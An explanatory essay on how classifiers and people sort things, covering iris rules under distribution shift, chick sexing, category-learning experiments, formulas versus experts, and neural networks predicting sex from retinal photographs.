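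Petal length and petal width each separate setosa perfectly from the other two species. The longest setosa petal is 1.9 cm and the widest is 0.6 cm, while no petal of the other species is shorter than 3.0 cm or narrower than 1.0 cm. A program that builds a classification tree has to pick one of the two measurements, and the choice is arbitrary. If it picks length, a reader may conclude that length is the important feature of setosa, even though width works equally well.

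Classifiers with similar scores can also disagree about individual flowers. Fisher's sum and the first discriminant each misclassify two flowers, but only flower 84 is misclassified by both. The disagreement is greater in Mardia's experiment with the sepals. The linear rule got 117 flowers right and the tree 119, yet they gave different answers for 18 flowers. The maximum-likelihood rule and the tree differed by only one in the number they got right, but disagreed about nine flowers. If the flowers were patients, the choice between two models with similar scores would decide the diagnosis wherever the models disagreed.

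Each of these rules is true of the 150 flowers. The measurements are so closely related that many combinations carry nearly the same information. Larger flowers have longer and wider petals, for example, so either petal measurement can stand in for the other. These relationships may differ in another population, and rules that agreed on the first set of flowers can then classify new ones differently. Data from other populations can therefore help to choose between rules that fit the original data equally well.

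### The petal-width cut on other colonies

Such data exist for the blue flags. Anderson's 1928 census of both species includes measurements from more than 2,000 plants in colonies from the Gulf Coast to Canada. He sorted the measurements into size classes and printed the number of plants in each class for every colony.

A web page called *Anderson Iris Data 1928* reconstructs these counts for use as test data. Anderson's tables sometimes give different numbers of flowers for different measurements of the same colony, and the reconstruction moves or removes values based on what the page calls "educated guesses". Individual counts may therefore be slightly off.

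The reconstruction also gives strong evidence that Fisher's virginicas came from Camden, Tennessee, where Anderson measured 50 virginicas for the census. When Fisher's 50 flowers are sorted into classes of the same width as those in the census, every class has the same count as at Camden, for all four measurements. So the standard table compares versicolor from Quebec with virginica from Tennessee. Camden has to be left out of any test because its flowers are the training data.

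Petal width is the best measurement to test. Anderson defined it as the greatest width at right angles to the length, so there is little doubt about what to measure. He measured only fully open, uninjured flowers, and normally one flower from each clone (a group of stems that have grown from one plant). As a check, he measured 20 flowers at four in the afternoon and again at seven the next morning, and got practically the same results. Petal length is less reliable, because the base of the petal has no sharp boundary and he measured from different points in the early years.

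The cut did badly at Bay Bridge, Ohio. In the reconstruction, 50 of the 62 virginicas there had petals no wider than 1.6 cm, so the rule would classify them as versicolor. It would make the opposite mistake at Conewango, New York, where at least 11 of the 29 versicolors that Anderson measured in 1924 had petals 1.9 cm wide or more. Another six were in the class from 1.7 to 1.8 cm, at the cut. Anderson's own summary supports the Conewango figures, since it gives a median petal width of 1.8 cm for that colony, compared with an average of 1.3 cm for the versicolors in Fisher's table.

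These two colonies are extreme cases, but the rule also does poorly on the census as a whole:

| | Fisher's table | Census without Camden |
|---|---|---|
| Virginicas with petals 1.6 cm wide or less | 4 of 50 | 751 of 1,543 |
| Versicolors with petals 1.9 cm wide or more | 0 of 50 | 31 of 571 |

Nearly half of the virginicas fall on the versicolor side. Even if every plant in the class from 1.7 to 1.8 cm counts as correct, the rule correctly identifies at most 63% of the blue flags, compared with 94% in Fisher's table. Calling every plant a virginica would be right 73% of the time, because the census contains far more virginicas than versicolors.

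This is a distribution shift, and Anderson described its cause. Virginica becomes a little larger towards the south and smaller towards the north. Flowers from Camden, in the south, have an average petal width of 2.0 cm. At Bay Bridge, on Lake Erie, the average is about 1.3 cm, the same as for Fisher's versicolors. The cut at 1.8 cm is a poor boundary between the species, although it worked well between one colony in Tennessee and one in Quebec.

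Testing the rule on held-out flowers from Fisher's table would not have revealed this, because they come from the same colonies as the training flowers. The rule would probably have been about 96% accurate on a test set of 30 of the 150 flowers.

The full discriminant, which uses all four measurements, is harder to test. Anderson's tables list each measurement separately, without showing which values came from the same plant. The reconstruction pairs them by size order, as if the plant with the longest petal always had the widest petal and the longest sepal. Its author admits that this will sometimes be wrong. The full discriminant therefore cannot be run on individual plants.

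It can still give an average score for a colony. The average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, so this calculation does not require matched measurements. It does require a correction to the reconstruction's sepal scales, which make the average sepal at Camden 5.7 cm long instead of the 6.6 cm in Fisher's table. After that correction, the two colonies compare as follows:

| | Bay Bridge (virginica) | Conewango (versicolor) |
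|---|---|---|
| Average sepal (cm) | 5.17 × 2.32 | 5.84 × 3.13 |
| Average petal (cm) | 4.04 × 1.31 | 4.24 × 1.70 |
| Discriminant score (cut at −5.91) | −4.7 | −4.5 |
| Sepal length ÷ petal length (cut at 1.295) | 1.28 | 1.38 |

The discriminant, which uses all four measurements, classifies the Conewango average correctly, where the petal-width cut had trouble. But it also puts the Bay Bridge average well on the versicolor side, so it would probably misidentify most of the virginicas there.

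The ratio of sepal length to petal length makes eight mistakes on Fisher's table, the most of the six rules, but it is the only rule that classifies the average flower of both colonies correctly. This fits Anderson's claim that each species keeps much the same proportions throughout its range even though its size changes. The virginicas at Bay Bridge have petals about a quarter shorter than those at Camden, but their sepals are shorter too, so the ratio changes much less than the petal width does.

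The evidence for the ratio rule is thin. The rule would misclassify the Bay Bridge colony if its petals were one millimetre shorter on average, and petal length is the measurement that Anderson took least consistently. The rule narrowly misclassifies Catawba, another Ohio colony of virginica, where the ratio is about 1.30. A proper test would need all four measurements from the same plants, in many colonies of both species.

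## Chick sexing and other sorting that people cannot explain

Anderson could list the marks he used to identify an iris, but chick sexers, who sort newly hatched chickens into males and females, often say they have no idea how they do it. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes one who said of a bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." People, like neural networks, can evidently sort by a pattern they cannot state. Someone else may still be able to state it, as two psychologists did when they described most of the chick sexers' pattern on one sheet of paper.

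### The bead

Egg producers want to remove male chicks early, because males eat feed, lay no eggs and keep the females from food and water. The obvious sign of a male, the comb, appears only a month after hatching. In the 1920s, after millennia of poultry farming, people in Japan found a visible difference between male and female day-old chicks. A Japanese delegation showed the sexing method to American hatcheries in 1934, and schools for chick sexers opened in Washington and California the same year.

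The sexer holds the chick in one hand and spreads the opening under its tail to expose a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that an expert looks at the bead for about half a second and sorts 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. The five professionals interviewed for the paper took about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and between two and six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. These are the sexers' own estimates, but hatcheries kept careful records because they paid by results. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid a cent for each correctly sorted chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer who was right less than 97% of the time would have owed it money.

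Trainees learned by sexing live chicks, which experts then checked. If the experts disagreed about a chick, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs. None of the five professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram. They described the skill as knowing a great many "types" of chick. One put the number at 45 for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand.

Biederman had tried on and off for almost 20 years to find the difference between the sexes in a published set of 18 pictures. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they found a simple contrast. The male's bead bulges outwards, while the female's is flat or hollow. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so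 they could explain the difference somewhat better than the popular story suggests.

To test the rule, Biederman and Shiffrar asked 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chick sexing to sort the 18 pictures, nine of each sex. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for. Everyone sorted the pictures again, presented in a new order.

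| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Beginners who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | (one attempt only) |

The instructed beginners also started to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 after it.

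After a minute's reading, the beginners were still not better sexers than people with decades of experience. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live chick can press on the bead and watch how it moves. In one picture, the angle made a female's hollow bead look convex, and all five professionals got it wrong. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type is, the professionals' score rose to 84%, still far below their record with live birds. The experiment also had no held-out pictures, so the beginners' 84% may be slightly too high.

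The sheet does not cover everything a sexer knows. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that the later years of practice are spent learning rare types in which the shape of the bead is unclear and the sexer has to recognise the particular type. But for most chicks, beginners could easily see the difference once someone had pointed it out. Researchers later taught ophthalmologists new cues in photographs of the retina in much the same way.

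Horsey thinks the same is true of other skills that feel like seeing the answer at a glance. Fluent readers, for example, feel that they recognise whole words. But when experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", they often said yes because it sounds like "rose", so they must have been converting letters into sounds without noticing. Experienced bird-watchers identify distant birds by a general impression they call "jizz". A crowd once gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised, and it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail, so the impression had depended on the tail. Applying this to chicks is an argument by analogy, but these examples show that experts' reports are a poor guide to whether they are using specific cues.

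### Categories that depend on two cues at once

Unlike the rule about the bead, some rules are hard to put into words even after someone has found them. The psychologist Gregory Ashby and his colleagues have studied such rules. *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning* (Ashby and Valentin, 2017) describes a typical experiment, in which people sort striped discs into two categories, A and B. The stripes vary in width and tilt. In the easy version only the width matters, and a learner soon arrives at "narrow is A, wide is B".

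In the hard version, the category depends on both properties together. As an invented example, suppose a disc belongs to A if its number of stripes is greater than a tenth of its tilt in degrees. A disc with six stripes belongs to A at a tilt of 40 degrees and to B at 80 degrees. Stripes and degrees are such different quantities that nobody can compare them directly by eye.

People see one disc at a time, press a button for A or B, and find out whether they were right. They can learn the hard version too, but much more slowly, after hundreds or thousands of discs. Ashby and Valentin call the best strategy for it "impossible to describe verbally". They also point out that the two versions are almost perfectly matched. On a graph of stripe width against tilt, rotating one by 45 degrees gives the other, so a standard clustering program would do equally well on both.

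The experimenter can state the rule as a weighted sum with a cut-off, in which the number of stripes minus 0.1 times the tilt must be greater than zero. The iris discriminant has the same structure, and subtracts roughly half the sepal length from the petal length. But the iris measurements are both lengths, so a botanist can turn them into a phrase such as "sepals less than 1.3 times as long as the petals". No everyday phrase combines stripes and tilt in this way. Whether people can put a rule into words therefore depends partly on the units in which its parts are measured.

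Ashby and Valentin attribute these results to two learning systems in the brain. One tests rules that people can reason about explicitly, and holds them in working memory. The other gradually links what a person sees to a response, as when someone learns a physical skill. They cite experiments in which delaying feedback by only 2.5 seconds impaired learning of the combined categories, while a 10-second delay had no effect on the simple ones. Swapping the two buttons after training also interfered more with the combined categories, while a second task that occupied working memory interfered more with the simple ones.

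Other psychologists think one system might be enough. If people have learned the harder categories less thoroughly, the same disturbance could easily reduce accuracy on them more. Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, propose a stricter test, which plots accuracy on one kind of category against accuracy on the other under various conditions. If a single quantity, such as the amount learned, determines both, the points should lie on one rising curve. The results of an earlier button-swapping experiment fit such a curve. The results of Dunn and colleagues' first experiment, on delayed feedback, did not, which favours more than one process. But the effect disappeared when they changed the pattern on the screen during the delay, which should make no difference under Ashby's theory.

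Lewandowsky, Yang and colleagues found that people's working memory capacity strongly predicted how well they learned both kinds of category, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which only one kind depends on working memory. Edmunds and colleagues showed in simulations that errors in identifying each learner's strategy could make a single process look like two.

Pigeons learned both kinds of category at the same rate, which is the best reply to the objection that one task is simply harder. Difficulty also makes it hard to explain why the second task interfered more with the easier categories. On balance, the evidence for two systems is good, but it depends too much on the details of the experiments. If there is only one system, some of the people who learned the hard categories may have been using complicated rules that they could have described, at least in part.

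### Giving people and machines the same features

Comparing a person with a classifier usually tests two abilities at once, extracting useful features from the input and combining them into an answer. In *The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition*, Parikh and Zitnick (2010) tried to separate them. They converted photographs of scenes and objects into lists of numbers that summarised properties such as colour and texture, and displayed each list as a grid of coloured blocks. Online volunteers, who never saw the photographs, looked at labelled grids from up to eight categories and then classified new ones. Ten standard learning algorithms received the same numbers.

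The best algorithm consistently beat the people, even though Parikh and Zitnick counted only the most accurate quarter of the volunteers. Those volunteers did about as well as a method that copies the label of the most similar training example. The volunteers stopped improving after somewhere between four and 16 examples, while the algorithms kept improving with more. When the researchers included some of the training grids in the test, people did no better on those than on new ones.

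In a trial of four ways to display the numbers, people classified 34% of cases correctly with coloured bars and 50% with a heat map, which the researchers then used for the main experiments. Another display might have helped people more. Still, people classified the original photographs far better than the machines of 2010 did, and they lost that advantage when they had to work from the machines' features. Parikh and Zitnick concluded that people did better because of the features they extract, not how they combine them.

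People do much better when the features suit them. In *Human vs. supervised machine learning*, Kühl, Goutier and colleagues (2020) used grids of nine squares, each black or white, and four hidden rules. The 44 participants, mostly students, saw five more labelled grids in each round and classified five new ones, until they had seen 50 labelled grids. A logistic regression (a weighted sum with a cut-off), a decision tree and a small neural network did the same with up to 100 labelled grids.

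| Hidden rule | People | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| At least one black diagonal | Their worst rule | Decision tree better than people, the others about level |
| At least one black row | Better than the algorithms up to 50 examples | Close to people's level from 55 examples |
| Exactly five black squares | At least 90% correct from 15 examples on | About 50%, no better than guessing, even with 100 |
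| Symmetrical pattern | Just under 90% after 20 examples | Clearly worse, though two of them slowly improved |

The differences make sense given how informative a single square can be. Every diagonal passes through the centre, so a black centre is a strong clue. If half the grids fit the rule, calling every grid with a black centre a diagonal would be right about 82% of the time. A decision tree finds a clue like this almost immediately. People often missed the rule, perhaps because squares that touch only at their corners do not look like a line.

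Counting is the opposite case. Among all 512 possible grids, any given square is black in 56% of those with exactly five black squares and in 48% of the rest, so a single square is nearly useless for telling the two groups apart. A logistic regression could add up the black squares, but it has only one cut-off, and the rule needs two, to exclude both four and six. People already know how to count. If a programmer gave the decision tree a column with the number of black squares, it would need only two cuts to apply the rule. Kühl and colleagues did not add such a column or tune the algorithms much, so the results show how three basic methods perform with very little data.

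People beat machines most clearly in an earlier test. Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*, devised 23 problems with pictures of random, meaningless shapes. In one problem, a small shape was either inside or outside a large one. In another, two shapes were either identical or different. Twenty people classified the pictures one by one, with feedback, until they got seven in a row right or gave up after 35. They succeeded in 397 of 460 attempts at a problem, after an average of about six examples. Someone guessing at random would get seven in a row on roughly one problem in ten, so luck explains few of these successes.

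With ten training examples from each category, the main learning algorithm did no better than guessing. With 10,000, its error rate fell below 10% on 11 of the 23 problems and below 25% on another five. Some of those successes came from shortcuts. In a problem about whether one shape was inside another, the black pixels were more spread out when the shapes were apart, so a simple cut-off on that spread was right 91% of the time.

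On one problem, though, the algorithm did better than people. Each picture contained three pairs of shapes, and the two shapes in a pair were either mirror images or plain copies. Nine of the 20 people failed to learn the difference. The algorithm made fewer than 4% errors after 100 examples and none after 1,000, because the researchers had given it features that detect repeating patterns across the whole image. These features expose symmetry, so they suited the problem better than those people used.

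Fleuret and colleagues doubted that any method of the time could match people on the test. Ten years later, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, reported that a deep network exceeded 90% accuracy on all the problems, although it had already been trained on ordinary photographs and still needed tens of thousands of examples for each problem. The gap in data has since narrowed in other tasks. In *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024), deep networks needed no more data than people to learn new classes of images, although they were slower to generalise to new images. The 2011 result therefore reflects the algorithms and features of that time more than a lasting limit of machines.

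### Why formulas often beat experts

If people are good at finding features but worse at combining them, a simple formula should often beat an expert who uses the same cues. Psychologists found this long before modern machine learning. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians with statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did as well or better in almost all the studies.

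Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives an example from the University of Illinois in which judges predicted the grades of first-year graduate students from ten cues, including test scores and earlier grades. The correlation between their predictions and the actual grades averaged 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula that put the ten cues on a common scale and weighted them equally reached 0.60.

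Formulas predict better than judges partly because they always give the same answer for the same file, whereas a judge may answer differently on different days. Dawes could estimate how much this consistency matters because researchers had also fitted formulas to the judges' own predictions. These formulas used each judge's typical weights, including the bad ones, but applied them without variation. Their average correlation was 0.50, well above the judges' own.

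The rest of the gap, from 0.50 to 0.60, came from the weights. Equal weights did well even though nobody had calculated them from the grades. When every cue points in a known direction and the cues overlap, many sets of weights give nearly the same ranking, as the iris rules did. A judge who gives far too much weight to one vivid detail can easily do worse.

Fast, complete feedback probably matters too. A trainee sexer gets a second opinion on a chick while the bird is still at hand, and learners in Ashby's experiments are told the answer within seconds. An admissions committee waits a year or more to learn how its students did, and never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. This may be why sexers reach 99% accuracy while experienced judges of people can remain less accurate than a sum of ten numbers.

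Formulas depend on people to choose the cues, however. Someone had to decide that test scores were worth recording and that higher scores were better. A formula also cannot use information that nobody recorded. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts, from a man's habits, that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

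## Predicting sex from photographs of the retina

People chose the cues for both Dawes's and Fisher's formulas. A deep neural network extracts its features from the pixels during training, so it may use some that nobody thought of measuring. The best-documented example is predicting a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. Networks can usually do this, although doctors have examined living retinas since the middle of the nineteenth century without noticing that men's differ from women's.

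The prediction has no medical use, because the patient's sex is already on file. Researchers like the task because almost every collection of eye photographs includes the patients' sex, so labels are plentiful and don't depend on anyone's judgement of the picture.

### How well the networks do

A fundus photograph is taken through the pupil and shows the back of the eye. The optic disc is a pale, round spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The main blood vessels spread out from it and arch above and below the macula, the area used for detailed vision. The centre of the macula is called the fovea.

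Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues were the first to show that a network could predict sex from photographs of the retina, in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017; published in a journal in 2018). They mainly wanted to predict risk factors for heart disease, including age, sex, smoking and blood pressure. They used almost 1.8 million photographs of 284,335 people, most of them patients at American clinics that screen for diabetic eye disease and the rest volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The AUC for sex was 0.97 on held-out people from each source, 12,026 from UK Biobank and 999 from the clinics.

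Later papers sometimes misreport this AUC of 0.97 as an accuracy of 97%. The AUC measures how often the network ranks a pair of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, in the right order, not how often it classifies a single photograph correctly. If the network's scores follow bell curves of equal width for men and women, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%.

That conversion works well on studies that report both numbers. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of 0.93, which should correspond to an accuracy of about 85%. Their actual accuracy was 86.5%. They were doctors who wrote no code, and instead uploaded 173,819 UK Biobank photographs to a Google service that designs and trains a network automatically. They then tested the network on later photographs of other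 participants.

Korot and colleagues also tried their network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where the camera was a different model and the patients were older and often had eye disease. Accuracy fell to 78.6%, and disease seems to account for most of the drop. The network classified 69.4% of photographs correctly when patients had damage at or near the fovea and 85.4% when they did not, which is almost as good as in UK Biobank.

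In the same study, the network also correctly predicted sex from about 77% of 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists had set aside as too poor to assess. For one test photograph, the person's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex. The network predicted the genetic sex, but the test used the recorded sex and counted this as a mistake. UK Biobank took the recorded sex from a central health registry, but participants could change it.

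Several other groups have tried the task with different patients. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used photographs of Malay, Indian and Chinese adults in Singapore and took their sex from their identity cards. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used all the pictures from a hospital eye department in Bern, whatever the disease or image quality. *Learning from small data* (Berk and colleagues) used a much smaller collection, as did two studies at the University of British Columbia. The first, *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), used healthy eyes, and the second, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*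 (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), used eyes damaged by diabetes.

| Study | Training photographs | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 | not given |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 | 86.5% |
| Betzler and colleagues | 137,511 | 0.87 per photograph, 0.94 per person | not given |
| Munk and colleagues | 102,720 | 0.80 | 73% |
| Delavari and colleagues, healthy eyes | 3,306 | 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets | not given |
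| *Learning from small data* | 2,170 and 1,746 | 0.60 and 0.71 | not given |
| Delavari and colleagues, diabetic eyes | 2,071 | 0.75 | 69% |

More training photographs help, but performance also depends on the patients. The Bern network had more than half as many training photographs as Korot's and did far worse. In Singapore, the AUC per person was 0.96 for people under 65 and 0.90 for older people, and it was slightly lower for Indian participants than for Malay and Chinese participants. The performance figure of 0.97 applies to well-framed photographs of people like those in the training data.

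### Anatomy or mascara

These networks might be detecting something unrelated to the retina. In the journal letter *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra et al. (2020) collected explanations from their colleagues. Most were anatomical, such as the distance from the disc to the fovea, but one was that the network was picking up traces of mascara or eyelashes.

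Dieck and colleagues called the idea that networks detect make-up whimsical, but make-up would be a good shortcut. The best evidence against it is that the networks depend on particular parts of the eye, whereas make-up would presumably leave traces whether or not the optic disc was in the picture. On 649 test photographs taken towards the edge of the retina, with the disc out of frame, Betzler's team found an AUC of only 0.69. Munk and colleagues examined 260 of their network's predictions by hand. It was right on 145 of the 206 photographs in which the disc and macula were visible, or 70%, and on 25 of the other 54, which is no better than guessing. Some of Munk's photographs may have been too blurred to show anything, so Betzler's evidence is stronger.

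Dieck and colleagues trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs, with an accuracy of 82.9%, and used it to test a genetic explanation. Most women have two X chromosomes, but each cell switches one of them off. Which one is switched off varies from cell to cell, so a woman's retina is a patchwork of two kinds of cell, and the network might have been detecting the patchwork. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and therefore no patchwork. If the explanation were right, the network should have classified their photographs as male. It classified 33 of 36 as female, so Dieck and colleagues rejected the explanation.

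The researchers also covered one part of each photograph at a time with a grey square and recorded how much the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly changed the score in 80% of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula did so in about half. The test did not reveal how these areas differ between men and women.

### Forty-two measurements

A group in Japan instead started from features that an eye doctor can already measure. In *Factors in color fundus photographs that can be used by humans*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) measured features such as the angles of the blood vessels in photographs of young adults and combined them in a weighted sum. They reported that this sum predicted sex correctly 77.9% of the time.

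They repeated the exercise in *Sex determination using color fundus parameters in older adults* (2023), with people over 40 on the Japanese island of Kumejima. This time they took 42 measurements from the right eye of each of 838 men and 815 women:

- the average red, green and blue at nine places, eight around the optic disc and one at the fovea
- the share of red in the total at each of those places
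- the angles at which two main arteries and two main veins leave the disc
- the angle of the line from the disc to the fovea
- the shape of the disc, as its shortest diameter divided by its longest

The model is a weighted sum, like Fisher's discriminant, but it chooses the weights differently. If *y* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and *s* is a person's weighted sum, the fitting procedure looks for the weights that maximise

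Σ [*ys* − log(1 + e^*s*)] − λ Σ (weight)²

The first part is high when the model gives each person's recorded sex a high probability. The second part is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets how strong it is. Without a penalty, 42 closely related measurements can produce huge weights that nearly cancel each other out and predict poorly for new eyes. The measurements here overlap considerably, because the share of red is calculated from the three colours already on the list.

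Yamashita and colleagues tested the model by leaving out one eye, fitting the weights to the other 1,652 and classifying the one left out, and they repeated this for every eye. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the accuracy as 80.4%.

That number is probably an AUC as well. In the 2026 paper, the researchers state that they measured the model's accuracy by the area under the curve, and the scores they list support this. Converted to a scale from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), the men's scores average 0.35 and the women's 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each group. For bell curves with these averages and spreads, a cut halfway between the averages would classify about 74% of people correctly, while the AUC would be about 0.81. Both Korot's and Dieck's teams also quote the earlier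 figure of 77.9% as an AUC. Yamashita and colleagues compare their 80.4% with "97% accuracy" for networks. If both numbers are AUCs, they can be compared, but neither is an accuracy.

The advantage of the weighted sum is that people can interpret it. Yamashita and colleagues report that, in their studies, women had more oval optic discs than men, main vessels that ran closer to the fovea, and a greener area around the disc. Anyone with a retinal photograph and free software can check these features.

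Dieck and colleagues, in a letter responding to the 2020 paper, reached part of the same answer by studying their network's classifications. They first drew boxes around the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs and fitted a linear discriminant to the boxes' positions and sizes, but the scores of men and women largely overlapped. Then they looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, and noticed the vessels near the disc. The angles between these vessels differed between the sexes, as Yamashita and colleagues had found. Yamashita's group had known to examine the vessels because an earlier MRI study had shown that women's eyeballs have a slightly different shape, which brings the upper and lower vessels closer together.

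The two groups disagreed about colour. Dieck and colleagues found no difference, and attributed this to how they had prepared the photographs. To sharpen the contrast, they had subtracted a blurred copy of each photograph from the original, which also removes most differences in overall colour. Their network reached 82.9% without that information, so colour isn't essential. But its predictions on the original photographs overlapped little with its predictions on the processed ones, and Dieck and colleagues took this as a sign that colour carries information about sex.

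### What the gap between 0.80 and 0.97 may mean

The difference between the weighted sum and the best network may reflect the amount of training data as well as patterns that people cannot see. Korot and colleagues wrote that the earlier score of 0.78 underlined the limits of features chosen by people, but their table shows that Yamashita's model had 111 photographs to learn from and theirs had 173,819.

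Much of the gap seems to be due to the amount of data, since networks trained on only 1,700 to 3,300 photographs had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.75. The weighted sum reached about 0.80 with 1,653 eyes. When data are scarce, measurements chosen by an ophthalmologist seem to work better than features a network has to learn. However, the Kumejima eyes were also easier to classify than most, because they were all healthy and the researchers had excluded the quarter of normal eyes in which they couldn't take every measurement.

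Some of the gap probably reflects unmeasured features. According to *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion*, women's retinas are thinner than men's, even after allowing for the length of the eye. Thickness is not among the 42 measurements, but it might slightly change how a retina looks in a photograph. Munk and colleagues found that three-dimensional scans, which do show thickness, raised their AUC from 0.80 to 0.90. A network can also use a cue that matters only in combination with another, which a weighted sum cannot. An example would be a greener disc area that indicated a woman if the eye was short but was uninformative if it was long.

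A fair comparison would require training both kinds of model on the same photographs. Until someone does this, the gap between their results is a poor measure of how much people still cannot see.

The measurements the model uses may partly reflect eye size. In the Kumejima data, people with a more masculine score had longer eyes, even within each sex. The differences between the sexes also seem to grow during childhood. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues followed 109 schoolchildren in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023), and the method's success rate rose from 56.3% at an average age of eight and a half to 73.1% three years later. Sex hormones are an obvious possible cause, since puberty begins at about that age.

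The 2026 study of Kumejima tested whether the score is related to smoking, high blood pressure or diabetes. Smokers had more masculine eyes than non-smokers, with an average score of 0.39 against 0.57. But 69% of the men smoked, compared with only 15% of the women, and within each sex smokers and non-smokers had almost the same score. Sex was therefore a confound, and a classifier trained to predict smoking could have used it as an effective shortcut. On Kumejima, a rule that calls every man a smoker and every woman a non-smoker has an AUC of 0.78, higher than the 0.71 that Poplin and colleagues reported for predicting smoking from the eyes of UK Biobank volunteers.

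Women over 50 with high blood pressure or diabetes had slightly more feminine scores than other women of that age. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that women with high levels of female hormones stay protected from these diseases until menopause and develop them afterwards. The finding is weak because only 21 women over 50 had diabetes, and when the researchers put sex, age and all the conditions into one analysis, only sex was related to the score.

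### Teaching ophthalmologists the difference

Nobody had yet shown in an experiment that specialists could not see the difference between male and female retinas. Specialists had never mentioned a difference, but this was weaker evidence because they had no reason to look for one. In 2023, Delavari and colleagues tested whether specialists could see it, and also tried to extract new cues from a network and teach those cues.

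The researchers first trained a network only on photographs of healthy eyes, because some eye diseases are more common in one sex and a network could use signs of disease to predict sex. On held-out photographs, the AUC was 0.66 for one source and 0.73 for the other. They then trained a second network on the same photographs with the sex labels shuffled at random, and it did no better than chance.

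To look for clues to what the network had learned, the researchers next made saliency maps, which marked the optic disc, the blood vessels and sometimes the fovea in both men and women. To find out what mattered in those places, they used a second technique, which gradually changes a photograph to push the network's output towards "male" or "female". Changing photographs towards "male" added thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels and made the disc sharper, while changing them towards "female" made the disc fade. The researchers used these impressions to write 14 specific predictions, for example that men's vessels have more branches and that the area around the disc is darker in men.

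The researchers then measured the 14 differences without the network, in 100 new photographs. They reported that nine were statistically significant, although their table shows ten. They did not test the tenth, which concerned vessels in the macula, any further. They measured the nine again in another 400 photographs, and five were still significant. The table below gives the size of each difference in standard deviations.

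| Prediction | 100 photographs | 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's vessels have more branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| Men's vessels have more branching points and ends | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| Men's vessels are longer in total | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| Vessels cover more of the upper quadrant near the temple in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
| The area around the disc is darker in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |
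| The disc is larger in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
| Vessels cover more of the whole picture in men | 0.59 | 0.01 | no |
| The vessel-free zone at the fovea is larger in women | 0.55 | 0.02, in the opposite direction | no |
| Vessels cover more of the lower quadrant near the temple in men | 0.51 | 0.05, in the opposite direction | no |

Every difference was smaller in the second set. This is normal when researchers select the largest differences from a small sample, because chance has inflated some of them. Disc size seemed to be one of the best cues in the first 100 photographs, but the difference almost disappeared in the next 400. Without the second set, the researchers would have included disc size in the lesson for doctors.

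Three of the five surviving measures describe how extensive the vessels are and rise and fall together, so the five results are less independent than they look. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That is reasonable for predictions made in advance, but with two-sided tests only the branches, the branching points and the darker area around the disc would have passed the usual threshold. The differences are also small. Men averaged 351 vessel branches and women 335, with a standard deviation of about 60 in each sex. A cutoff halfway between those averages would classify only about 55% of people correctly.

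The darker area around the disc may be the same thing Yamashita's group found. To measure brightness, Delavari and colleagues converted the photographs to grey with a standard formula that gives green the most weight, so a greener area comes out brighter. If so, two groups on different continents found the same difference between women and men, one by measuring features doctors already knew about and the other by starting from a neural network.

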